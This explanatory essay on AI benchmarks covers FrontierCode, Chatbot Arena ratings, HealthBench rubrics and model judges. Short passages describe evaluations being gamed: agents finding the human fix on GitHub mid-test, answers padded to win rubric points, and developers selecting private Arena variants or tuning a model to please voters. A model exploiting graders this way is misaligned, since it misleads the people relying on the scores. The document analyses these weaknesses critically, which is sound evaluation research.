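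Even with flawless items, a score would depend on the scaffold and on chance. METR, which used patches from Epoch AI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, notes that these runs tend to score lower than developers report for the same models, perhaps because developers tune their scaffolds more carefully. Success on an item can also vary between attempts, so OpenAI made 64 runs with o3 before deciding which items the model could not reliably solve. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points by the formula Miller applies to AI tests. A lead of one or two points on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weak evidence that one model is better at such tasks in general.

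In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), the review of 445 benchmark articles that *EvalSafetyGap* cites for its figures on statistical tests, Andrew Bean and colleagues examined how widespread such weaknesses are. The 29 expert reviewers assessed construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the ability people take it to measure. They found problems in how the articles defined that ability, chose tasks and scored the results. The definition matters for SWE-bench because a high score is good evidence that a model can change an existing Python project so that certain tests pass, but much weaker evidence of its ability in software engineering as a whole, which also involves deciding what to build, writing tests and responding to reviewers.

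### FrontierCode

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built FrontierCode to score patches on whether a maintainer would merge them, without having to ask one each time. The first version, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks and the marking criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task.

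Ordinary tests check whether the patch works, and the project's own tools check formatting and whether the code still builds. Other checks limit which files the patch may change and by how much. The grading system also runs the AI's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code hasn't detected the bug. A language model can adapt the ordinary tests to the names the AI has chosen, so that a good solution doesn't fail just because its names differ. A model judge then assesses qualities such as readability and good design.

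The maintainer who wrote the task decides which of these criteria are blocking, meaning the maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails any blocking check scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, fails a blocking check on five, and meets criteria worth 80% of the weight on each of the others. Its pass rate is 50%, but its score is 40%. Published FrontierCode scores are therefore not direct estimates of how many patches a maintainer would merge, even if every blocking check is right.

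Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with tasks from 55% more repositories and 43% more blocking criteria. The new criteria put more weight on requirements that a good developer would infer from the code, such as fixing the same bug in a second place that the instructions do not mention. The table gives Cognition's results for eight models on both versions.

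| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% on version 2.0 for its newer Claude Fable 5.2, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*.

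It is still unclear how well these scores match maintainers' decisions. The task authors tried to cheat their own criteria with deliberately bad patches, wrote valid alternative solutions to see whether the criteria would wrongly fail them, and produced four solutions of differing quality to check that the scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report a rate of false positives (bad patches that pass) 81% lower than on SWE-Bench Pro, but elsewhere the same announcement gives 81% as the reduction in errors of both kinds, including good patches that fail. They do not report how often a maintainer who had not seen the criteria would reach the same verdict on the same patch, which METR's method could show.

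In one of their own examples, the task was to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the others directly. The output on the screen is identical, but the patch fails a blocking check because a later change to the function might affect only the first line. The criticism is fair, but another maintainer might well have merged the patch and asked for a tidier version later. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, so a blocking check written by one person may partly reflect that person's taste.

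FrontierCode may also be stricter than the projects themselves. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the patch the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found subtle faults in the merged patches. These changes make the tasks better tests of good code, but weaken the claim that the score reflects what maintainers would accept.

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that they do not leak into training data. As a result, outsiders cannot audit them one by one, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench, and Cognition has a commercial interest in how coding agents compare. Models can still find answers online during a test. METR had to discard several runs in which the agent had found the human fix on GitHub. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition scores such runs as zero.

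The scaffold also differs between models. Epoch AI lists Claude Code, Codex, mini-SWE-agent and Devin among those used, so each score reflects a combination of model and scaffold. Cognition averages five runs at each level of reasoning effort and publishes the highest average. Because the averages are uncertain, picking the highest raises scores slightly, and more so for models that offer more levels.

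### Whether test scores still rank models correctly

Test scores that are too high may still show which model is best, because the order stays the same if every model loses about half its passing patches at review. Results from June 2026 give this some support. The SWE-Bench Pro scores below and Claude Fable 5's FrontierCode score come from The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and the other FrontierCode scores come from Lu and colleagues.

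| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | FrontierCode, 50 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.2% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.2% | 4.7% |

SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierCode rank the models in the same order, even though nearly a third of SWE-Bench Pro's items are broken. The agreement at the bottom of the ranking means little, since the gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on FrontierCode is less than one task out of 50. FrontierCode also relies partly on its own tests, so some agreement is to be expected. Still, a model that is far ahead on tests probably writes better code too.

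The argument is much weaker for models with similar scores. In METR's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63 patches that passed the tests, GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. METR also used the results to estimate how long a task each model could complete half the time. GPT-5 ranked second of the five models when the estimates were based on the tests, but tied for last when they were based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the exact rankings are uncertain. Small changes in what a benchmark rewards can also reorder close competitors. Cognition's table ranks SWE-2 third on FrontierCode 1.1, where only three points separated third place from sixth, and sixth on version 2.0.

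Contamination and coding style differ between models, so they can change how the models rank. Training may make this worse, because developers often train models on tasks that a program can score, and models with more of this training could improve faster on tests than on the qualities maintainers look for. METR found that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When it counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the evidence that the gap is widening is weak.

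Someone forecasting how much programming work AI can take over also needs to know what share of a model's patches maintainers would merge, not just how models rank. Evaluators could estimate that share by sending maintainers a random sample of each model's passing patches. Suppose a model passes 80% of 500 items and maintainers would merge 30 of 50 sampled patches. The estimated share is then 0.80 × 0.60 = 48%, with a standard error of about 6 points. That is too imprecise to separate close competitors, but precise enough to show that the 80% pass rate is far above the share maintainers would merge. Evaluators would need a separate sample for each model, because a correction based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have made GPT-5's estimate too high.

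## Chatbot Arena and ranking by public votes

A program can't test the answers to most of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a cover letter or a holiday plan. Chatbot Arena, a website that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, has users judge the answers to their own prompts. A user types any prompt and receives answers from two unnamed models. The user may continue the conversation with both, and then votes for the better one, a tie or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

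Both models in such a battle answer the same prompt, but nobody selects the prompts to be representative. In *Chatbot Arena*, the founders' account of the site, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted the prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest holding only about 1% of the prompts. They also expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, so the variety reflects what these groups like to ask chatbots, which may differ a lot from how people use AI at work.

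By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes. In January 2026 its operators shortened its name, by then LMArena, to Arena and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. In August 2026 the main text leaderboard was based on over 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr's *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*. Arena also runs separate leaderboards for web development, images, search and other uses.

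### From votes to ratings

A plain win rate would reward models for meeting weak opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, avoids this by giving each system a strength and assuming that the odds of A beating B are the ratio of their strengths:

P(A beats B) / P(B beats A) = strength of A / strength of B

Arena reports the strengths on the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings:

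rating = 400 × log₁₀(strength) + constant

Multiplying a model's strength by ten adds 400 points to its rating. A 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, or a win rate of 91%, for the stronger model. For a gap of d points, its predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Suppose A beats B in 560 of 1,000 votes, and B beats C in 600 of 1,000. The odds for A over B are 560/440 = 1.27, so the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.27) = 42 points. Its standard error is about 174/√(n·p·(1−p)), which is 11 points here. No votes compare A and C directly, but the rating model predicts their result by multiplying the odds, which is the same as adding the rating gaps.

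| Pair | Votes | Odds | Rating gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 560 to 440 | 1.27 | 42 | 20 to 64 |
| B over C | 600 to 400 | 1.50 | 70 | 48 to 92 |
| A over C | none | 1.91 | 112 | 81 to 143 |

A should therefore beat C about 66% of the time, with a 95% interval of 62% to 70%. In practice Arena fits all the ratings to all the votes at once.

Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, since adding 100 points to every score would not change any prediction. The site set the scale by fixing the open model Mixtral-8x7B at 1,114 points, according to Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They also explain that a tie counts as half a win for each model.

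The gaps at the top are now small. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reproduced the text leaderboard for the last week of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and a margin of error of 10, based on 4,255 votes. Gemini 4 Argon, also from Google, had 1520 with a margin of 5, and Claude Opus 4.7, in tenth place, had 1501. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon implies a win rate of 51%, or anywhere from about 49% to 53% given the margins of error. Its 26-point lead over tenth place implies that voters would prefer it only 54% of the time.

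### Where the assumptions fail

The prediction for A and C depends on one number being enough to describe each model. Suppose voters instead prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 60 to 40. This can happen if each model beats the next on two of three qualities that voters care about, such as accuracy, clarity and warmth. If the pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry gives all three models the same rating and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. More votes would narrow the margin of error but would not correct the prediction.

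Ratings hide disagreement between groups in a similar way. If half the voters are programmers who choose A 80% of the time, and half are novelists who choose B 80% of the time, the two models get equal ratings. If some of the novelists then leave, A's rating rises even though the model has not changed.

The gap between two models can vary widely by topic. Chiang and colleagues used a model as the judge to compare GPT-4 with the open model Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but only 53% on recommending films. These estimates are rough because each rests on 30 prompts, but they correspond to rating gaps of over 500 points and about 23 points. A model's overall rating therefore depends heavily on how many visitors ask about each topic.

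The mix of prompts changes over time. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. They also simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its results from the earlier mix still influenced the ratings. In May 2026 the operators began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that they had turned into battles. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles bring in longer and harder prompts and more coding.

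The margins of error also assume that votes are independent, but one person may vote any number of times, and many visitors send the same prompts. The AI company Cohere, where several of *The Leaderboard Illusion*'s authors work, receives prompts from the site because its models compete there. When Singh and colleagues removed repeats from those prompts, the total fell by about a fifth. Repeated prompts make the true error larger than the simple formula gives, as several questions about one document do in a reading test. Since September 2025 Arena has removed the votes of people whose voting patterns look statistically abnormal, which helps with careless or dishonest voters but does not make the remaining votes independent.

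### How good the votes are

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues checked the public's judgement by asking graduate students to act as experts on a random sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students did not know which model had written which answer, and checked facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with these experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of the battles against one model and 79.4% of those against the other.

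These figures sound high, but everyone chose GPT-4-Turbo most of the time, so chance alone would have produced much of the agreement. Against Llama-2-13b, voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of battles and one expert did in 89.4%. If every verdict is treated as a win or a loss, chance agreement is

0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 0.746

Observed agreement was 72.8%, which gives a kappa slightly below zero. The same calculation gives kappas between 0.18 and 0.42 for the other three comparisons of voters with experts, and 0.51 and 0.16 for the two comparisons of experts with each other. Ties make these figures approximate, but a single vote is clearly weak evidence.

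A rating can still be useful, because mistakes that favour neither model mostly cancel out in the ranking. But careless votes pull every win rate towards 50%, which shrinks the gaps between ratings. GPT-4-Turbo's 81.2% win rate over Llama-2-13b among voters corresponds to a lead of 254 points, while the two experts' verdicts correspond to leads of 329 and 370.

Huang and colleagues tested reliability by searching for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the ranking. In a public sample of 57,477 votes from the GPT-4 era, removing two was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large influence because a result affects a model's score more the further it is from the predicted result. When a model with a predicted win rate of 95% loses, its score falls almost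 twice as much as it would after a loss to an equal.

The finding means that the top two models were practically tied. It does not mean that ratings swing wildly from day to day, because nobody would remove exactly those two votes by accident. Huang and colleagues ran the same search on results from the NBA, the American basketball league, where no voter has to judge who won, and found that removing 17 of 109,892 games would change the top team.

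MT-bench, in which expert graders compared answers to 80 fixed questions, was the most robust AI ranking that Huang and colleagues examined. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. They think the expert graders and carefully written questions probably explain this. But MT-bench also had only six models, and a ranking is harder to change when the gaps between models are wider.

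### Correcting for style

Mistakes that always favour the same kind of answer do not cancel out, however many people vote. Length is an obvious candidate, since even the practising lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study tended to prefer longer answers. Arena's remedy is style control, which Arena's *FAQ* describes as extra features in the Bradley–Terry model. In simplified form, the formula becomes

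log-odds that A wins = (log strength of A − log strength of B) + b × (how much longer A's answer is) + similar terms for formatting

The computer estimates b and the strengths together from all the votes. If A beats B in 60% of all battles, but in only 52% of those where the answers are equally long and similarly formatted, the correction reduces A's lead from 70 points to 14.

Style control can't show why voters prefer longer answers. If a model writes more because it is thorough, the correction removes points the model deserved. It also doesn't adjust for traits that nobody has measured, such as flattery or unjustified confidence. The right correction may differ between uses. In August 2025 the operators made uncorrected ratings the default for search, because style affected votes there differently from ordinary chat.

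Arena has since used the same technique on two biases in the votes from converted chats. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation.

Developers can also train a model specifically to please voters. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in Chatbot Arena. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). They then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

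### Private tests and access to data

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unreleased variants on the site before the release of Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. A developer could see each variant's rating privately and then release only the best one. Singh and colleagues argue that this inflates ratings and that only a few favoured companies knew how to do it.

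Part of the gain from choosing the highest-scoring variant is luck. If 27 identical copies of a model each receive 1,000 votes against equal opponents, each rating has a standard error of about 11 points. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings will be about two standard errors, or 22 points, too high. With 3,000 votes each, it will be about 13 points too high. Singh and colleagues showed that identical models can receive different scores by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

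LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that those two scores were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the better of two scores benefits from this noise. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks to zero as people vote on the released model. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a much larger gain, but their paper reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. LMArena also objected that the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena's estimate is the more convincing measure of how much a developer gains from luck.

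But variants usually do differ. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. If part of that difference is real, new votes will not remove it. LMArena considers testing several variants a benefit, because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Willison objected that the practice encourages companies to submit dozens of models and hide all but one of the results. Both points are reasonable, but the model that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, and companies that test more variants can select more strongly for what those voters like.

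The two sides also disagreed about access to data, which developers can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. LMArena answered that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. Much of the gap between the last two figures arises because Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models separately. Adding the 8.9% for those models brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

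"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested whether Arena data helps by training three copies of a small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% of it. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies beat a rival model 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. Their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not improve. LMArena pointed out that a model had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show how much human voters' ratings would rise. It is still good evidence that training on Arena prompts can improve answers to similar prompts without improving a model generally.

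Both sides have a commercial interest, since Cohere's models compete on the site and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers. LMSYS (2024), the research group then running the site, had described anonymous tests with private results in a policy it published in March 2024. LMArena said any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and promised to state this explicitly in future, which suggests the earlier rules had not made it clear.

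Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still let developers test several variants in private. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to receive a public rating. If it collected those votes before release, Arena labels the score preliminary until the model has enough new votes. Arena also publishes a list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles while the official list had only 47.

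### What a rating can support

The gap between two models' ratings predicts how often Arena's visitors would prefer one model's answers to the other's on the prompts they bring. This helps a company choose a model for a general chatbot, but it is much weaker evidence about specialised work. On the text leaderboard in late November, Gemini 4 Argon was second and GPT-6 Astra was not in the top ten, but GPT-6 Astra did much better than Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode 2.0. Ratings from different Arena leaderboards are not comparable because each leaderboard has its own scale. For example, the web development leader had 1822 points and the text leader had 1527, but this does not mean that the web development leader is the better model.

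Votes are also a poor test of correctness. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the extra disagreement between voters and experts to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. In 2026 Arena began separately measuring factual accuracy on its text and search leaderboards by extracting checkable claims from answers and verifying them.

A rating also doesn't show whether a model is good enough, because it is only relative. The share of "both are bad" votes is not a reliable absolute measure either, because voters' standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose over time among the same voters, so newcomers with higher standards can't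 fully explain the increase.

Preferences were much steadier. In 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, equivalent to a lead of about 220 points. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period (20.6%) as at the beginning (19.4%). The researchers could remove most of the drift for any one model by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month. Evaluators who want to track satisfaction over the years would therefore need to keep some old models in the battles.

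## HealthBench and scoring by written rubric

HealthBench, a suite of medical conversations that OpenAI released in May 2025, uses rubrics to give each answer its own score. An Arena rating only shows how a model compares with other models.

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. It contains 5,000 conversations in which patients or clinicians ask a chatbot for help, and the tested model has to answer the last message in each. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to expose chatbots' weaknesses, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with 48,562 different criteria in all. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and instruction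 following, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

### From criteria to a percentage

A criterion can be worth up to 10 points, and criteria that describe faults carry penalties. Suppose a mother writes that her three-year-old, who weighs 14 kg, has had a temperature of 39°C since the morning but is drinking and playing. She asks how much paracetamol to give and whether to go to hospital. An invented rubric for this conversation might look like this:

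| Criterion | Points | Does the answer do this? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | 10 | Yes | 10 |
| Gives a correct single dose for the child's weight | 8 | Yes | 8 |
| Asks whether the child has had other medicines containing paracetamol | 6 | No | 0 |
| Advises giving plenty to drink | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Uses words that a parent will understand | 2 | Yes | 2 |
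| Recommends aspirin | −10 | No | 0 |
| Says that a fever of 39°C is dangerous in itself | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The judge is a model, GPT-4.1 in the original version. It receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, decides whether the answer meets it, and then does the same for the next criterion in a separate request. Software adds up the points and divides them by the most that an answer could earn:

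score = points earned / total of the positive points = (10 + 8 + 4 + 2 − 5) / 30 = 63%

A model's HealthBench score is the average of its scores on all the conversations. It depends on the weights as well as the marks. If the physician had made the question about other medicines worth 10 points instead of 6, the same answer would have scored 19/34, or 56%.

The score also changes when a model answers the same message again. The technology site TechRound reports that the worst of 16 answers could score a third below the average. These differences mostly average out over 5,000 conversations, so the overall score is much steadier. But a patient usually reads only one answer, so a high average can hide the risk of a poor one.

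### How well the judge agrees with physicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1's marking by having physicians mark some of the same answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting data, which contain 60,896 marks from 186 physicians across 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one answer and one criterion, and most were marked by two physicians. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

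The physicians agreed in 77.5% of cases, but a grader who marked every criterion as met would agree with a physician 77% of the time. If exactly two physicians graded every case, their kappa would be about 0.36.

OpenAI used a different measure, macro-F1, which also prevents a careless grader from scoring well. For the verdict "met", F1 is twice the number of cases both graders mark as met, divided by the total number of "met" verdicts they give between them. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the one for "not met". The careless grader would get 0.87 for "met" and zero for "not met", an average of 0.44. Two physicians who each pass 77% of cases and disagree on 22.5% would get 0.85 and 0.51, an average of 0.68.

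GPT-4.1, the judge, scored 0.709 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google shows above its search results, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. The judge thus agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

However, the check covers only 34 criteria that HealthBench reuses in many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care. In the study of Google's summaries, these shared criteria made up 15% of the total, and physicians had written each of the others for a single conversation. GPT-4.1 could be better or worse at marking those.

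Agreement also varies between rubrics. Two physicians marked 911 items for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. Their agreement was 0.756 by macro-F1 and 0.51 by kappa, but their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A rubric score for a single conversation is therefore very imprecise, even when the average over thousands of conversations is precise.

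Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' overall strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed about those in between. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when the medical question itself had no settled answer. Clearer conversations should therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in it.

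### HealthBench Professional and long answers

In April 2026 OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which tests chatbots on work that clinicians might give them. Its three areas are consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* from Becker's Physician Leadership. GPT-5.4, a newer model, grades the answers, and the main comparisons average the scores of eight answers to each conversation. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* lists scores of 59.0 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 43.7 for answers written by physicians.

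Models had already outscored physicians on the original HealthBench. This doesn't show that the physicians gave worse advice, since a physician may sensibly leave out details that earn points under a rubric. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* describes a useful second test, in which a panel of physicians compared models' answers directly with those of other physicians. The panel can consider things that aren't in the rubric.

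Long answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, so a chatbot could gain points by adding every warning sign and possible diagnosis to each answer, even though this would make its answers harder to use. OpenAI adjusts scores for length to counter this. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and every further 500 characters lower it by 2.99 points on HealthBench and 1.47 on HealthBench Professional. Shorter answers gain points at the same rate. OpenAI estimated these rates by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings.

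The adjustment can matter more than the difference between models. These are the HealthBench results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026):

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before adjustment | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.7 |
| Average length in characters | 1,922 | 1,514 | 1,567 |
| Score after adjustment | 51.4 | 55.0 | 53.3 |

Two-thirds of Sol's 3.6-point lead over GPT-5.5 Instant comes from the length adjustment. Luna earned slightly fewer points than GPT-5.5 Instant but scores 1.9 points higher after the adjustment, and OpenAI describes it as an improvement on every health evaluation. Rewarding short answers is reasonable, but the adjusted score estimates what an answer would have earned at a standard length, rather than reporting the share of points it earned. The adjustment rates may also be wrong for other companies' models, which might gain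 more or less from longer answers.

Anyone comparing published HealthBench scores therefore has to check whether they include the adjustment and which judge produced them. The public version of the test in Inspect Evals' *HealthBench* uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge by default, a smaller model than the GPT-4.1 that OpenAI used.

### Errors that no criterion covers

The main advantage of a rubric is that anyone can inspect each mark. If the mother's answer scores 63%, a physician can see that it lost six points for not asking about other medicines, and can dispute that decision. Researchers can also recalculate the scores without criteria that don't suit their purpose, as *Does the Citation Matter?* did by removing those about seeking medical care.

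But the rubric covers only what its author thought of. Suppose the answer gives the right dose of paracetamol and then says to repeat it every two hours, which could poison the child. The invented rubric has a criterion for the single dose but none for how often to give it, so the answer still scores 63%.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They had OpenAI's o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, then used other models to insert one medical error into each copied answer, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed dangers and invented studies. Clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

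The most common result was a tie between the original and the altered answer. Farrow and colleagues counted a pair as 1 if the original scored higher and 0.5 if the two tied, so a rubric that could not detect the errors would average 0.5. HealthBench averaged 0.599, and HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5. HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than 11 in HealthBench, so there are fewer chances that one of them covers the incorrect fact. Reviewers unanimously considered some types of error serious, including wrong doses, but these were among the errors that rubrics detected least well.

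Real errors may be easier or harder to detect than planted ones, and nobody had verified that the original answers were free of errors. Still, a different judge would not solve the problem, because equal scores were again the most common result when Farrow and colleagues had two other models mark a sample of the HealthBench pairs.

They also tried adding a criterion for each type of error. This detected 91% of the invented studies, but the judge often rejected real studies too, especially those published after its training data ended. Checking each claim against search results found many errors that the rubrics had missed. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but it is unclear how many of those claims were wrong.

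Developers who train models on rubric scores have another reason to worry about these gaps. Farrow and colleagues cite research in which such training made answers more complete but less accurate.

### Average credit or passing every criterion

HealthBench gives partial credit, so an answer can omit something essential and still score well. The alternative is to count an answer as a success only if it meets every criterion. If a rubric has 20 items and a model has the same chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, its chance of meeting all 20 is that chance raised to the 20th power.

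| Chance of meeting each item | Average credit | Answers that meet all 20 items |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 82% |

An improvement from 95% to 99% looks small as average credit, but it more than doubles the share of complete answers.

Real failures are not independent, and average credit doesn't show how they are distributed. One model might miss a single item worth 5% of the credit in every answer, while another meets all the criteria in 19 of 20 answers and none in the other. Both average 95% credit, but the first model never meets all the criteria and the second does 95% of the time. The first may still be the better choice if the item it misses is trivial and a completely wrong answer would be dangerous.

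Requiring an answer to meet every item also magnifies marking errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 3% of the items that an answer meets, a perfect model averages 97% credit, but only 54% of its answers pass a 20-item rubric. Longer rubrics make this worse, so pass rates from 10-item and 40-item rubrics are not comparable.

This rule makes sense only when every item is essential, but most rubrics mix essential and desirable items. FrontierCode's blocking criteria are a sensible compromise. None of these rules would penalise the advice to repeat the dose every two hours, because the rubric has no item for it.

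### What other tests show about model judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges from nine providers. Most of the work used pairwise comparisons. On MT-bench, where experts had already compared the answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at only 0.51, although it chose the same winner as the experts 84.9% of the time. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points below the percentage of agreement.

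Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. They put chance agreement at about a third because there are three possible verdicts (either side wins, or they tie). At that rate, 85% agreement would give a kappa of (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775. The percentages exclude comparisons that the experts called a tie, whereas kappa apparently includes them, so much of the gap probably comes from judges choosing a winner where the experts saw none.

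The results on consistency are more worrying. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should favour each position half the time. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B deviated from an even split by 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Yet both were extremely consistent on repeated tests, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988.

Stronger judges are usually less biased. Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a point of an even split. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. HealthBench avoids this bias because its judge sees one answer at a time.

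A model that judges answers well on one benchmark can judge them poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-bench and the second-lowest on JudgeBench, which includes mathematics and coding problems where one answer is objectively correct. Agreeing with people's preferences and detecting mistakes are evidently different skills.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested AI judges that give a score instead of choosing a winner. It compared their scores with experts' scores on school essays, biology answers, attempts to order DNA online and responses to harmful requests. The simplest method was to give the model the whole rubric and ask for one score. With this method, GPT-4.1's scores differed from the experts' by an average of 4 to 13 points on a 100-point scale. On two of the tests, its average error was 9 and 25 points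 lower than that of the weaker automatic graders RAND used as a baseline.

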